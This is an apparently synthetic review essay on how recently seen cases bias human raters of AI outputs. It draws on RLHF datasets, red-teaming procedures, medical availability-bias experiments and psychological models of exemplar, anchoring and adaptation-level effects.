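# Recently seen cases as a source of bias in human feedback and safety rating

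## How human judgments train and test AI systems

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on people to judge what the chatbots write, both when they train a model and when they test it. Some of these people are safety graders, who label text for harm. Suppose a grader reads an answer that explains how to make a poisonous gas from two cleaning products, and marks it harmful. The next answer names the same two products, but it comes from a guide to safe cleaning and warns the reader to keep them apart. The correct label is "harmless", but the grader may mark it harmful too because the earlier answer is still fresh in mind.

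A look-alike case shares surface features with an earlier case but has a different correct answer. There is little direct evidence on how often look-alikes and other earlier items mislead the people who rate AI systems, or on whether the resulting errors affect the finished model. There is more evidence from medicine, where physicians in experiments have misdiagnosed patients because they resembled a recent one, and from text labelling, where the label a person gives a text can depend partly on the text before it. Much of what we can say about AI raters is therefore inferred from other work, and how well the inference holds depends on the particular rating job.

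### From a choice to a trained model

The usual way to train a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three stages: people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

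*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a dataset of human preferences. Two language models answer the same prompt. A rater reads both answers and either picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks "neither response is valid". The rater then justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people rate each pair, and the researchers average the three judgments that agree best. They discard pairs on which even those three disagree widely, and any pair that a rater called invalid.

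The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the rater in this example chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The adjustment is larger than it would have been for a choice of A, because the reward model had given B a probability of only 0.27.

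In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Wang and colleagues had their model write four answers to each prompt, in batches of 64 prompts. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot from becoming too different from its starting version.

The formula has no term for what the rater saw before the pair. If an earlier item changed the rater's choice, training still treats that choice as information about the two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the pipeline assumes the rater has a preference and the task captures it, and they list presentation order among the things a reward model should not learn. Testing for order effects requires a random presentation order, one of several diagnostic features that they find current datasets typically lack.

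### Three rating jobs

Raters supply the data for this pipeline by comparing answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the rater sees a conversation and two candidates for the next reply. Under the guidelines, the rater scores the candidates from 1 to 5 on each of five scales, including correctness and helpfulness, before choosing between them. More than 6,400 people took part and the dataset holds 40,476 samples, with an estimated average of 20 to 30 judgments per person. The published account of the procedure doesn't include the order in which raters saw the samples or how many they judged in one sitting, so readers can't use it to determine whether a choice depended on the previous pair.

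The public website Chatbot Arena has better records of when people made their judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects the pair as "both are bad". The site chooses the models, but the visitor chooses the questions and how many to ask. The public log gives the two models, the vote, a timestamp and a coded voter identifier derived from the network address, so a researcher can put one voter's choices in order. However, the log leaves out the text of the prompts and answers, so the researcher cannot tell whether an item resembled the one before it.

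Some batches of items are much shorter. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should and should not disclose, gave each annotator guidelines, one practice example and then six randomly drawn items per assignment. Annotators marked whether each of two responses leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, and then said which they preferred overall. An annotator's standard has little time to shift over six items. However, the practice example is also an earlier case, and if every annotator gets the same one, any bias it introduces will not average out across annotators.

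Raters usually judge harm one item at a time. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts that someone might send to a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale had two fixed examples, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100, and raters used their own values in between. Each person rated all 150 prompts in a different random order. The median session lasted 65 minutes, including questionnaires, so a typical rater averaged less than half a minute per prompt. The set also contained attention checks, and the researchers excluded eight people who failed one.

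*PluriHarms* would be a good place to look for the cleaning-guide mistake. About two thirds of its prompts come from the middle of the harm scale, where raters have the most reason to hesitate. In addition, a language model wrote eleven versions of each starting prompt, from innocent to plainly harmful, and the final set may contain two versions of the same prompt. Such a pair is close to a look-alike case, although Li and colleagues designed the set to study disagreement between people with different values.

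Red-teamers, who try to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults, make their own test items. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's outside testers receive instructions and an interface. The instructions may list known weaknesses and priority risks or leave the tester free to explore, and the interface may show several outputs side by side. Testers record the prompt and the output, the type of problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and how they arrived at that level. OpenAI has then used testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, its staff had GPT-4 write more prompts based on them. One tester's idea can therefore shape a test that runs for years on other models.

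The number of attacks each person makes varies widely between red-teaming studies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people worked for about 45 minutes each and made an average of four attacks, which the study sorted into 52 successes, 14 ambiguous cases and 16 failures. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for teaching models which instructions take priority, 127 remote workers each took on ten assignments, each with a different type of task, and shared a cash bounty for attacks that worked. They averaged between 33 and 52 attempts per task, depending on the model under attack. The paper does not report the order of the assignments. Because a program can grade every task, an earlier success could hardly distort the verdict on a later attack, but it could still influence which attack a worker tried next.

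When a person does decide whether an attack worked, the standard is often vague. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or prompt without stating them. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. A person without a written criterion has to form their own, and recent cases are an obvious basis for it.

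### What counts as an effect of earlier cases

An order effect is any change in a judgment caused by the item's position in a series or by what came before it. A grader shows an order effect, whatever the reason, if they give a crude joke 40 out of 100 at the start of a series but would have given it 55 at the end. An exemplar effect is narrower because it depends on how closely the current item resembles a particular earlier one. The grader in the opening case shows an exemplar effect if they mislabel the cleaning guide after the answer about poisonous gas but label it correctly after a soup recipe. One possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because an example of it comes easily to mind.

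Order effects can shift a judgment towards the previous item or its label (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). With assimilation, a mild insult might score 60 after a vicious one and 45 after a greeting. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives an example of contrast from ordinary text labelling. One annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the following texts as less subjective than they otherwise might have. This is one person's impression, not a measurement. Random ordering doesn't remove an order effect, but makes it fall on different texts for different annotators. Each annotator in that project saw the texts in a different random order, and the paper suggests that this may explain part of the disagreement between them.

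How much an earlier item can shift a judgment probably depends on whether the judgment is absolute or relative. An absolute judgment rates one item against a standard held in mind, such as "harmful" or "both are bad". A relative judgment compares two items seen together, such as "A is better". In a model by Chen and colleagues, a voter perceives two answers, A and B, as having qualities qA and qB, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" if both qualities are below r, and otherwise picks the better answer. If the qualities are 6 and 4, the vote is "A is better" with a threshold of 5 but "both are bad" with a threshold of 7, although A's lead over B is the same. A gradual change in r is called threshold drift.

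Chen and colleagues draw on older psychology research, which holds that people make absolute judgments by comparison with things they have met recently, while choosing between two visible answers needs no remembered standard. By that reasoning, harm grading is more exposed to bias from recent cases than comparison is. Comparisons may still be affected. A rater who has just caught an invented citation may check the next pair for invented citations and choose differently as a result. The earlier case has then changed the perceived quality of the responses without changing the rater's threshold. A single task can also involve both kinds of judgment, as with the "neither response is valid" option in HelpSteer3-Preference.

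Factors other than the content of earlier items can also bias a series of ratings. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place on the screen or in the prompt. Wang and colleagues checked for it by averaging all preferences on their scale from −3 to 3. The mean was −0.003, so raters as a group hardly favoured either position. That check could miss an effect of the previous sample. Fatigue makes people careless as a session goes on, and learning makes them quicker or more accurate. Both can produce order effects in the broad sense, whatever the earlier items were about.

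In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) recorded enough data to distinguish several of these effects. They had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers, as text or as speech, on a slider from 1 to 100. Each person rated 20 pairs in a balanced random order, hearing or reading the two answers in each pair one after the other. The second answer was rated about 2.6 points higher in the fitted model, which is a position bias in time. Ratings did not drift over the 20 trials, so there was no sign of fatigue or of a moving threshold. People got faster, which Broukhim and colleagues interpreted as practice rather than declining effort because the ratings held steady.

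The previous pair may still affect ratings even if the average stays flat over 20 trials. If a strong pair lowers the next rating and a weak pair raises it, the two effects cancel out in the average when the pairs appear in random order. Finding such an effect requires comparing ratings of the same item after different predecessors, which takes a record of what each rater saw and when.

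## Physicians misled by a recent similar case

Medical researchers can make that comparison because they decide what each physician reads and in what order. Half of the physicians might first read about a patient with hepatitis, and the other half about a patient with a bowel disease. Everyone then diagnoses the same jaundiced patient, who has neither disease. If more physicians in the hepatitis group answer "hepatitis", the earlier case is the likely reason.

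### The Rotterdam experiments

Later researchers keep returning to *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), an experiment by Silvia Mamede and colleagues at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. Mamede's team recruited 36 internal medicine residents (qualified doctors still training in their specialty), half in their first year and half in their second.

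In the experiment, the residents first read six cases that came with a diagnosis and judged whether the diagnosis was right. They then diagnosed eight new cases quickly, by first impression. Four of these were look-alikes of cases from the first set. Finally, the residents diagnosed the four look-alikes again by "reflection", a structured reanalysis of the findings. The table gives mean scores out of 4.

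| | Look-alike cases, first impression | Other cases, first impression | Look-alike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alikes than on the other cases (p = 0.03). They also gave the diagnosis from the first phase about twice as often when they had seen the matching case (1.44 times per resident, against 0.72). Residents can get a hard case wrong for many reasons, so the increase in that particular wrong diagnosis is stronger evidence that the earlier case misled them than their worse performance is.

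The first-year residents scored higher on the look-alikes, by almost as much as the second-years scored lower (p = 0.046). Across all 36 residents, the averages were 1.79 for look-alikes and 1.81 for other cases, so having seen a similar case had no overall effect.

Mamede and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. According to the account in Health Imaging, physicians rely more on quick, non-analytical reasoning as they gain experience, so a recent case is more likely to mislead them. That could explain why the first-years escaped harm, but not why they did better. Perhaps the earlier cases reminded them of diseases they knew poorly. Their improvement could also be due to chance, but if chance can raise the scores of 18 people by 0.61 points, the 0.64-point drop among another 18 could be due to chance too.

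*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), a follow-up by Henk Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, has a clearer result. In the study, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Two resembled the disease they had read about, two resembled the other disease, and four were fillers. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 0.56 for cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 for cases resembling the other (p = 0.016). Residents mistook a case for one of these diseases about twice as often if they had read its entry (a mean of 0.61, against 0.29).

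This effect appears in the whole sample, without splitting the residents by experience. Reading an encyclopedia article was enough to produce it, and the residents did not have to meet a patient or make a diagnosis. However, each resident's score rests on only two cases of each kind.

### Reflection or a second look

Reflection seemed to correct the bias in both experiments. Second-year residents' scores on the look-alike cases rose from 1.55 to 2.03 in the 2010 experiment. In the Wikipedia study, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.71, the same as for cases without a misleading predecessor.

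The residents always reflected after they had read each case and committed to an answer. A second attempt and more time might have improved their answers even without a structured method. To isolate the effect of reflection, the researchers would have needed some residents to look at the cases again without instructions. To show that reflection counteracts bias in particular, they would also have needed residents to reflect on the other cases, which the residents didn't do in either experiment.

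Part of the gain may have been general, because the first-year residents' score also rose by 0.28 even though they had shown no bias on the look-alikes. If a second look would also have raised the second-years' score on the other cases by 0.28, from 2.19 to 2.47, their score of 2.03 on the look-alikes would still have been 0.44 lower. The original gap was 0.64, so on that assumption reflection removed about a third of the bias, although a reader of the headline result might think it removed most of it. The match between 0.71 and 0.70 in the Wikipedia study is open to the same doubt.

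An older experiment also counts against a strong claim for careful thought. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) asked some residents and general practitioners to diagnose skin disorders from a quick first impression, and others to argue for each listed alternative before choosing. Similar earlier cases influenced both groups to much the same degree. However, those earlier cases pointed to the right answer, so the careful group had no error to correct.

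### When earlier cases help

Brooks, Norman and Allen belonged to a group at McMaster University in Canada that had studied the influence of single examples since the 1980s, mostly with photographs of skin. Much of the influence they found helped the physician. In the 1991 experiments, residents did better on a case if they had already seen a similar case of the same disease, while a dissimilar case of the same disease helped less. The residents must therefore have used details of the earlier case as well as the idea of the disease, which makes this an exemplar effect in the strict sense. The effect was still present after two weeks.

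The effect of a single exposure can last longer than that. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (1988), Norman, Brooks and colleagues showed general practitioners 32 slides of skin conditions, half of which the practitioners had rated for typicality at least four weeks earlier. The error rate on typical slides was 31% for those seen before and 46% for new ones, while on atypical slides it was 48% and 60%. The repeated slides were identical, so the study measured the effect of recognizing a slide and didn't test the effect of seeing a similar one. In a later review, Norman and Brooks estimated that similarity to a specific earlier example accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in the dermatology studies.

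Remembering earlier cases can also mislead people. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, taught people rules for diagnosing skin conditions. They found that the choice of practice examples still substantially biased people's later accuracy.

In *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation* (1999), Hatala, Norman and Brooks taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), each with a short story about the patient. The test included new ECGs whose stories resembled the earlier ones but whose correct diagnoses were different. The residents read 46% of ECGs correctly when the story was unfamiliar and 23% when it resembled an earlier one. The students did equally well in both conditions.

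The cases resembled each other in the patient's story, although the evidence for the diagnosis was in the tracing. Irrelevant details seem to bias judgement in other diagnostic tasks as well. Young, Brooks and Norman (2011) found that people leaned towards a diagnosis when the patient's identity was familiar from an earlier case of it. They also reported more symptoms supporting that diagnosis than supporting an equally plausible alternative, so familiarity affected what they noticed as well as what they concluded.

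The effect of experience varies across these studies. Hatala's residents were misled but the students were not, which matches the pattern from Rotterdam. Yet Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) found that preclinical medical students improved by relying on similarity to earlier cases, while residents improved by analysing features. With only 12 students, the study is limited evidence, but it does show that instructions can change how much a person relies on resemblance.

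### A null result among experienced physicians

The main evidence against the effect comes from the same Canadian tradition. In *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020) tested medical students, emergency medicine residents and fully qualified emergency physicians. Participants first verified the diagnosis in a set of clear-cut cases, some of which matched a later test case. The researchers wrote the test cases to fit two diagnoses equally well. A case might have five features of pneumonia and five of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Ten experienced physicians checked that each test case was balanced.

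Call the two diagnoses A and B. If a recent case biases the next diagnosis, people who have just seen a case of A should answer A more often than people who have just seen a case of B. They did not:

| Earlier case | Share answering A |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis A, similar patient | 36% |
| Diagnosis B, similar patient | 36% |
| Diagnosis A, different patient | 44% |
| No matching case | 47% |

The published significance tests don't help interpret these figures because the reported values are inconsistent. Monteiro and colleagues give an F value of 7.28 with a p value of 0.28, but with their degrees of freedom, an F that large gives a p value below 0.001. The test for diagnosis B has the same fault. The numbers of residents and qualified physicians also differ between the abstract and the methods. It is therefore safer to rely on the percentages, which settle the main point whichever printed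 number is wrong. An earlier case of A and an earlier case of B led to the same share of A diagnoses, so even if the four conditions differ by more than chance, they don't differ in the way that availability bias predicts.

Monteiro and colleagues then rescored the answers, counting either A or B as correct. Residents and qualified physicians were right 98% of the time, which left almost no room to improve. Students were right 73% of the time without a matching earlier case and 84% to 94% of the time with one. The earlier case helped the students, apparently by reminding them of the whole family of diagnoses, as may also have happened with the first-year residents in Rotterdam.

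I think many readers will conclude that this weakens the earlier findings less than it first appears to, because the two designs test different things.

The earlier diagnosis was wrong for the new case in the Rotterdam experiments, and a resident who knew enough could rule it out. It was half right in the Canadian experiment, so nobody there could make the error that the Rotterdam researchers counted. Monteiro and colleagues also think their careful balancing of the cases may have "extinguished the very effect" they were looking for, because an experienced physician who sees such evenly matched evidence will think of both diagnoses anyway.

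### Knowing what separates two diseases

If a recent case misleads people who can't tell two diseases apart, teaching them the difference should protect them. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tried this with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

In the two-hour training, residents practised diagnosing diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case they wrote down a diagnosis, then listed in a table the findings for it, the findings against it, and the findings they would have expected but did not see. They did the same for the alternative diagnoses and marked the features that belonged to only one disease. Afterwards they compared their tables with those of four experts.

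A week later the residents rated the likelihood of the diagnosis in five cases, one of which was either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled viral hepatitis, but all six had other causes. Residents without training on the relevant diseases scored 0.24 out of 1 on the cases that resembled the one they had just seen, and 0.41 on the rest. Residents with the relevant training scored 0.40 on the cases that resembled the recent one.

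There is a catch in the comparison of 0.24 with 0.41. Every resident trained on one of the two sets of diseases. Those whom the trial counts as untrained had practised on the other set, and the other set is where the 0.41 comes from. Their low score of 0.24 therefore reflects both a misleading earlier case and a lack of practice. Sorting the four published averages by whether the resident had practised on the diseases in question separates the two:

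| | No practice on these diseases | Practice on these diseases |
|---|---|---|
| After a similar earlier case | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Without a similar earlier case | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The earlier case lowered residents' scores by 0.12 without practice and by 0.01 with practice. Mamede and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is now weaker. In this arrangement, their significant result (p = 0.02) shows that practice on a group of diseases improves diagnosis of those diseases. Their comparison of the two groups' overall scores, 0.33 and 0.38, tests whether practice helps more after a misleading case, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The overall effect of exposure was not significant either (p = 0.12).

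Specific errors followed a similar pattern. Without practice, residents gave the similar case's diagnosis to an average of 0.60 of the three look-alikes when they had recently seen that case, and 0.36 when they had not. With practice, the averages were 0.30 and 0.25.

A second study from the same year, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), involved no training. It took 62 residents in Rotterdam through the usual two steps, with four look-alike cases each. The residents then took a fast recognition test. After seeing the name of a disease, they had at most two seconds to decide whether each of 24 findings, shown one at a time, belonged to it. The researchers split the residents into two groups at the median score on the findings that best distinguish similar diseases.

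Residents in the lower half gave the recent diagnosis to an average of 0.97 of the four look-alikes, compared with 0.61 when they had not seen the similar case (p = 0.06). In the upper half the averages were 0.35 and 0.52, so these residents were, if anything, less likely to repeat a diagnosis they had just seen (p = 0.28). Across all residents, exposure made no clear difference (p = 0.43). The two halves did about equally well on cases without a similar predecessor, which suggests that the upper half was not just better at everything. However, residents' level of knowledge was not experimentally assigned, and they took the test after making the diagnoses, which could have influenced their scores.

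Residents in both halves spent longer on a case when they had recently seen a similar one (79 seconds instead of 76). The resemblance apparently slowed them down, but the extra time protected only those who knew what to look for.

Except for the Wikipedia study, the Rotterdam group's experiments share a weakness. They found no significant overall effect of exposure, so the case for bias rests on subgroups. The affected subgroup also changed, from more experienced residents in 2010 to less knowledgeable ones in 2020. These findings can be reconciled, since a second-year resident may have learned to trust first impressions without having learned every distinguishing feature. But the excess of one specific wrong answer deserves more weight than any account of who is most at risk, because it recurs across the experiments.

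### Hospital records

Studies of real hospitals have larger samples, but researchers can't control the order of cases. In *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, Ly (2021) examined whether physicians tested more patients for pulmonary embolism after diagnosing a case of it. The study used records of 7,370 physicians and 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at 104 hospitals for US military veterans.

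Physicians normally tested 9.0% of these patients for embolism. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, the rate rose modestly, by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Ly compared each physician with their own earlier behaviour and adjusted for the patients' recorded risk factors. Two checks support a specific link to the embolism diagnosis. Testing for embolism did not clearly change after a physician diagnosed a collapsed lung, and physicians who had just seen an embolism did not clearly order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays.

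The rise was no longer statistically significant after ten days, but later estimates are too imprecise to show that it had ended. More importantly, ordering a test is different from making a diagnosis. If physicians normally test too few patients, the recent case may have improved their decisions, and Ly's data can't rule that out.

The physicians' behaviour in Manasvini Singh's study of childbirth, published in *Science* in 2021, is easier to call an error. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, the study covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals. After complications in a caesarean, a physician was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally. After complications in a vaginal delivery, the physician was 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to perform a caesarean. The ranges come from different versions of the statistical model.

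*Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary by Li and Colby (2021), adds details that bear on the role of memory. Only the physician's last delivery mattered, and the effect disappeared when the two deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. More experienced physicians switched more often, and switching was associated with slightly worse outcomes for mothers and babies. The Harvard physician Bapu Jena, writing for Tradeoffs, found the analysis convincing but noted that the records don't contain the original birth plan, so they can't prove that the complication caused the switch.

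The physicians in Singh's study were reacting to a bad outcome, and the effect held after adjustment for how similar the two patients were. It is therefore an order effect, but there is little reason to call it an exemplar effect. The same is true of several older findings that Ly reviews, such as physicians prescribing fewer blood thinners after one of their patients taking the drug had a serious bleed. People who grade text rarely learn that a label led to a bad outcome, so this source of error is less relevant to them.

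*Effect of background case characteristics on decisions in the delivery room* (2010) found a much larger shift among obstetricians, in the opposite direction from the diagnostic studies. Researchers sent 1,247 obstetricians five hypothetical cases, including a borderline candidate for a caesarean. Of those who read the borderline case after uncomplicated ones, 75.4% chose a caesarean, compared with only 52.2% of those who read it after serious cases, most of which called for a caesarean. The borderline case apparently looked more serious next to easy ones. This contrast effect was similar among physicians with different levels of training.

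### From residents to graders

The two directions make sense if the physicians were doing different tasks. A resident naming a disease asks which known pattern the case fits, and a recent example makes the resident more likely to name the same disease again. An obstetrician deciding on surgery asks whether a case is serious enough, and recent examples change what counts as serious. Safety graders do both. After an answer about poisonous gas, the guide to safe cleaning might seem harmful because it names the same products, or especially harmless because the previous item was much worse. None of the medical experiments tested these two influences in opposition, so they don't show which is stronger.

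The experiments resemble grading more closely than they resemble medical practice in one respect. Written cases leave out cues that a doctor would get from a real patient, and Mamede and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their findings apply to practice. A grader, however, judges a piece of text with all the available information on the screen. Graders may also work faster than the physicians did. The residents in the 2020 knowledge study took well over a minute per case, while the raters in *PluriHarms* averaged less than half a minute per prompt.

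The two tasks differ more in the form of the answer. A resident has to produce a diagnosis from memory, where a recent one comes to mind more easily than hundreds of others, while a grader picks from a few visible labels. This difference should weaken the bias in graders but need not remove it. Brooks and colleagues gave their physicians a list that always included the correct diagnosis, and similar earlier cases still had an effect.

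Case difficulty probably matters more. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and residents in the Brazilian trial scored below 0.5 in every condition. An earlier case has little room to influence a grader who can classify an item at a glance. The risk should be highest for borderline items and for graders who don't know which features separate a harmful text from a harmless one that resembles it.

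For the result to carry over to rating, look-alikes must also turn up soon after the items they resemble. In the experiments, the researchers made look-alikes a quarter to a half or more of the test cases. In a rating queue, most similar items may well deserve the same label, in which case remembering the last one helps the rater, as it helped the physicians who looked at skin slides. The share of look-alikes in real queues therefore matters as much as the size of the bias, and it will vary with how a company selects its items.

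Graders see far more cases than the residents did. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the bias may grow when a physician meets several similar patients in a row. Monteiro and colleagues expect any single case to have less influence as a person accumulates examples. Both could be true of a grader who has labelled thousands of texts, if a single recent item no longer biases the next rating but a run of similar items still does.

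## How an earlier case changes the next judgment

A grader who has just seen the answer about poisonous gas might mark the safe-cleaning guide harmful because the guide brings that answer to mind, or because the last score they gave was high. The same grader might instead mark the guide harmless because it looks mild after something so dangerous, or because two harmful items in a row seem unlikely. Each of these four explanations has its own literature in psychology or economics, and they differ on which way the grader will err, which items are at risk and how long the risk lasts.

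### Remembering a similar example

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) noted in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that recent examples usually come to mind more easily than old ones. The risk of a traffic accident, for instance, feels higher for a while after one sees an overturned car. Their account of availability has no formula and does not specify how strongly one particular case will affect another. Exemplar models, which treat classification as retrieving similar examples from memory, are more exact.

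Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store individual examples and classify a new item by its similarity to them. The probability of a label is the item's total similarity to the examples with that label, divided by its total similarity to all examples. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, gives each example a weight as well. With two labels, the formula is:

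P(harmful) = H / (H + A)

H is the sum of weight × similarity over the stored harmful examples, and A is the same sum over the acceptable ones. In Nosofsky's paper, the weight is how often the person saw the example in training. Jones and Sieck (2003) point out in *Learning Myopia* that this weighting alone produces no recency effect, because an example from last month counts as much as one from a minute ago. To produce a recency effect, the modeller has to make each example's weight shrink as new items arrive.

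Suppose a grader reads a borderline item, and older examples add a total weight of 1.0 to "harmful" and 1.0 to "not harmful". The probability of "harmful" is 1.0/2.0, or 0.50. If the grader has just seen a similar harmful item that adds 0.8, the probability rises to 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. A harmful item on an unrelated subject might add only 0.05, which gives 1.05/2.05, or 0.51. Once the similar item's weight has halved to 0.4, the probability falls to 1.4/2.4, or 0.58.

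Medin and Schaffer calculate similarity by multiplying across features, with 1 for a perfect match and values near 0 for a clear mismatch. One decisive difference can therefore outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin looks human in most respects, but nobody classifies it as a person. Similarly, if two texts name the same products (1.0) and nearly match in tone (0.9) but differ in purpose (0.1), their similarity is 0.09. For a grader who ignores purpose, only the first two features count, and the similarity is 0.9. This could explain why physicians who knew what separates two diseases were less likely to repeat a recent diagnosis.

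Under the formula, how much experience protects a grader also depends on how quickly memories fade. If they never fade, older examples might contribute 100 to each side, and a new look-alike would move the probability only from 0.500 to 0.502. But if every example loses a tenth of its weight with each new item, all the past examples together never weigh more than ten times as much as the newest one, however long the grader has worked. A veteran would then be about as susceptible to the newest example as someone who has graded a few dozen items.

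Jones and Sieck tested the role of similarity on 100 students, who each diagnosed 150 invented patients with one of two invented diseases. Each patient had one or two of three possible symptoms, and the students learned the right answer after every case. When the diseases came in random order and two successive patients had identical symptoms, students put the probability of a disease about 15 points higher if the previous patient had had that disease rather than the other. The effect was smaller when the patients' symptoms were less similar.

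A second experiment, with 237 students, allowed a cleaner look at the very first carry-over, from patient one to patient two:

| Symptom values shared by the first two patients | Students who repeated the first patient's disease |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 19% |
| 1 of 3 | 30% |
| 2 of 3 | 55% |
| 3 of 3 | 87% |

Exemplar retrieval explains the rise but not the figures well below 50%, because a stored example can only add support for its own disease. Jones and Sieck suggest that the students expected the two diseases to be about equally common, and so took a patient very different from the previous one as a sign of the other disease. This reversal mostly disappeared over the full session.

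### Starting from the last score

Anchoring can occur even when the earlier case doesn't resemble the next one. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. People seemed to start from the number and adjust too little, and paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

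A rater's own previous score could serve as the starting point for the next one. Tversky and Kahneman give no formula for this, but a simple version would be:

score(t) = (1 − a) × x(t) + a × score(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the score the item would get on its own, and a is the strength of the anchor. With a = 0.1, an item that would score 50 on its own gets 53 after a score of 80 and 47 after a score of 20. Only a tenth of that three-point shift carries over to the next item, so the influence fades quickly.

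In the wheel experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced medians 20 points apart, so a = 0.36. Raters should be much less susceptible because they have the item in front of them, while few people know much about the membership of the United Nations. The wheel's number was also a possible answer to the same question, whereas a rater's last score belongs to a different item. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) is somewhat closer to the rater's situation, since it found that people also adjust too little from starting values they produced themselves.

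Better evidence comes from experiments in which people rate the loudness of each tone in a series with a number and are never told a correct answer. *Recency Effects as a Window to Generalization* (Jones, Love and Maddox, 2006) describes one such experiment, by Jesteadt, Luce and Green in 1977. People tended to give a tone a high number if they had given the previous tone a high number, as anchoring predicts. But with the previous number held constant, they gave a tone a higher number after a quiet tone than after a loud one.

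### Judging against a moving reference

Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which he developed from the 1940s, offers an explanation for the repulsion. People judge a stimulus against a neutral point, and that point is a weighted average of what they have met so far. For a series of items, one can write the idea as an update rule:

r(t) = (1 − k) × r(t − 1) + k × x(t − 1)

The reference r moves a fraction k of the way towards each item's severity x, and the grader responds to the difference between the current item's severity and r. The table shows a short series with k = 0.2 and r starting at 50.

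| Item | Severity | Reference before the item | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50.0 | +40.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 58.0 | +32.0 |
| 3 | 90 | 64.4 | +25.6 |
| 4 | 60 | 69.5 | −9.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 67.6 | −47.6 |
| 6 | 20 | 58.1 | −38.1 |
| 7 | 60 | 50.5 | +9.5 |

Items 4 and 7 are equally severe, but item 4 falls below the reference and item 7 above it. A grader who labels everything above the reference as harmful would give that label only to item 7. With k = 0.2, a single item's influence halves about every three items, so the effect of one severe text is brief unless others follow it. A reference that moves this way is one possible cause of threshold drift.

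Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from 1965, replaces the average with an item's position between the mildest and most severe items in the set and its rank among all the items. In a set with severities of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the item of severity 50 lies halfway along the range, which gives it a range value of 0.5. It ranks above four of the other five items, so its rank value is 0.8. If the two values count equally, its rating is 0.65. In a set with severities of 10, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the same item still lies halfway along the range but ranks above only one of the other five, so its rank value is 0.2 and its rating is 0.35. Fixed examples at both ends of a scale, such as those in *PluriHarms*, might steady the range but would not remove the effect of rank.

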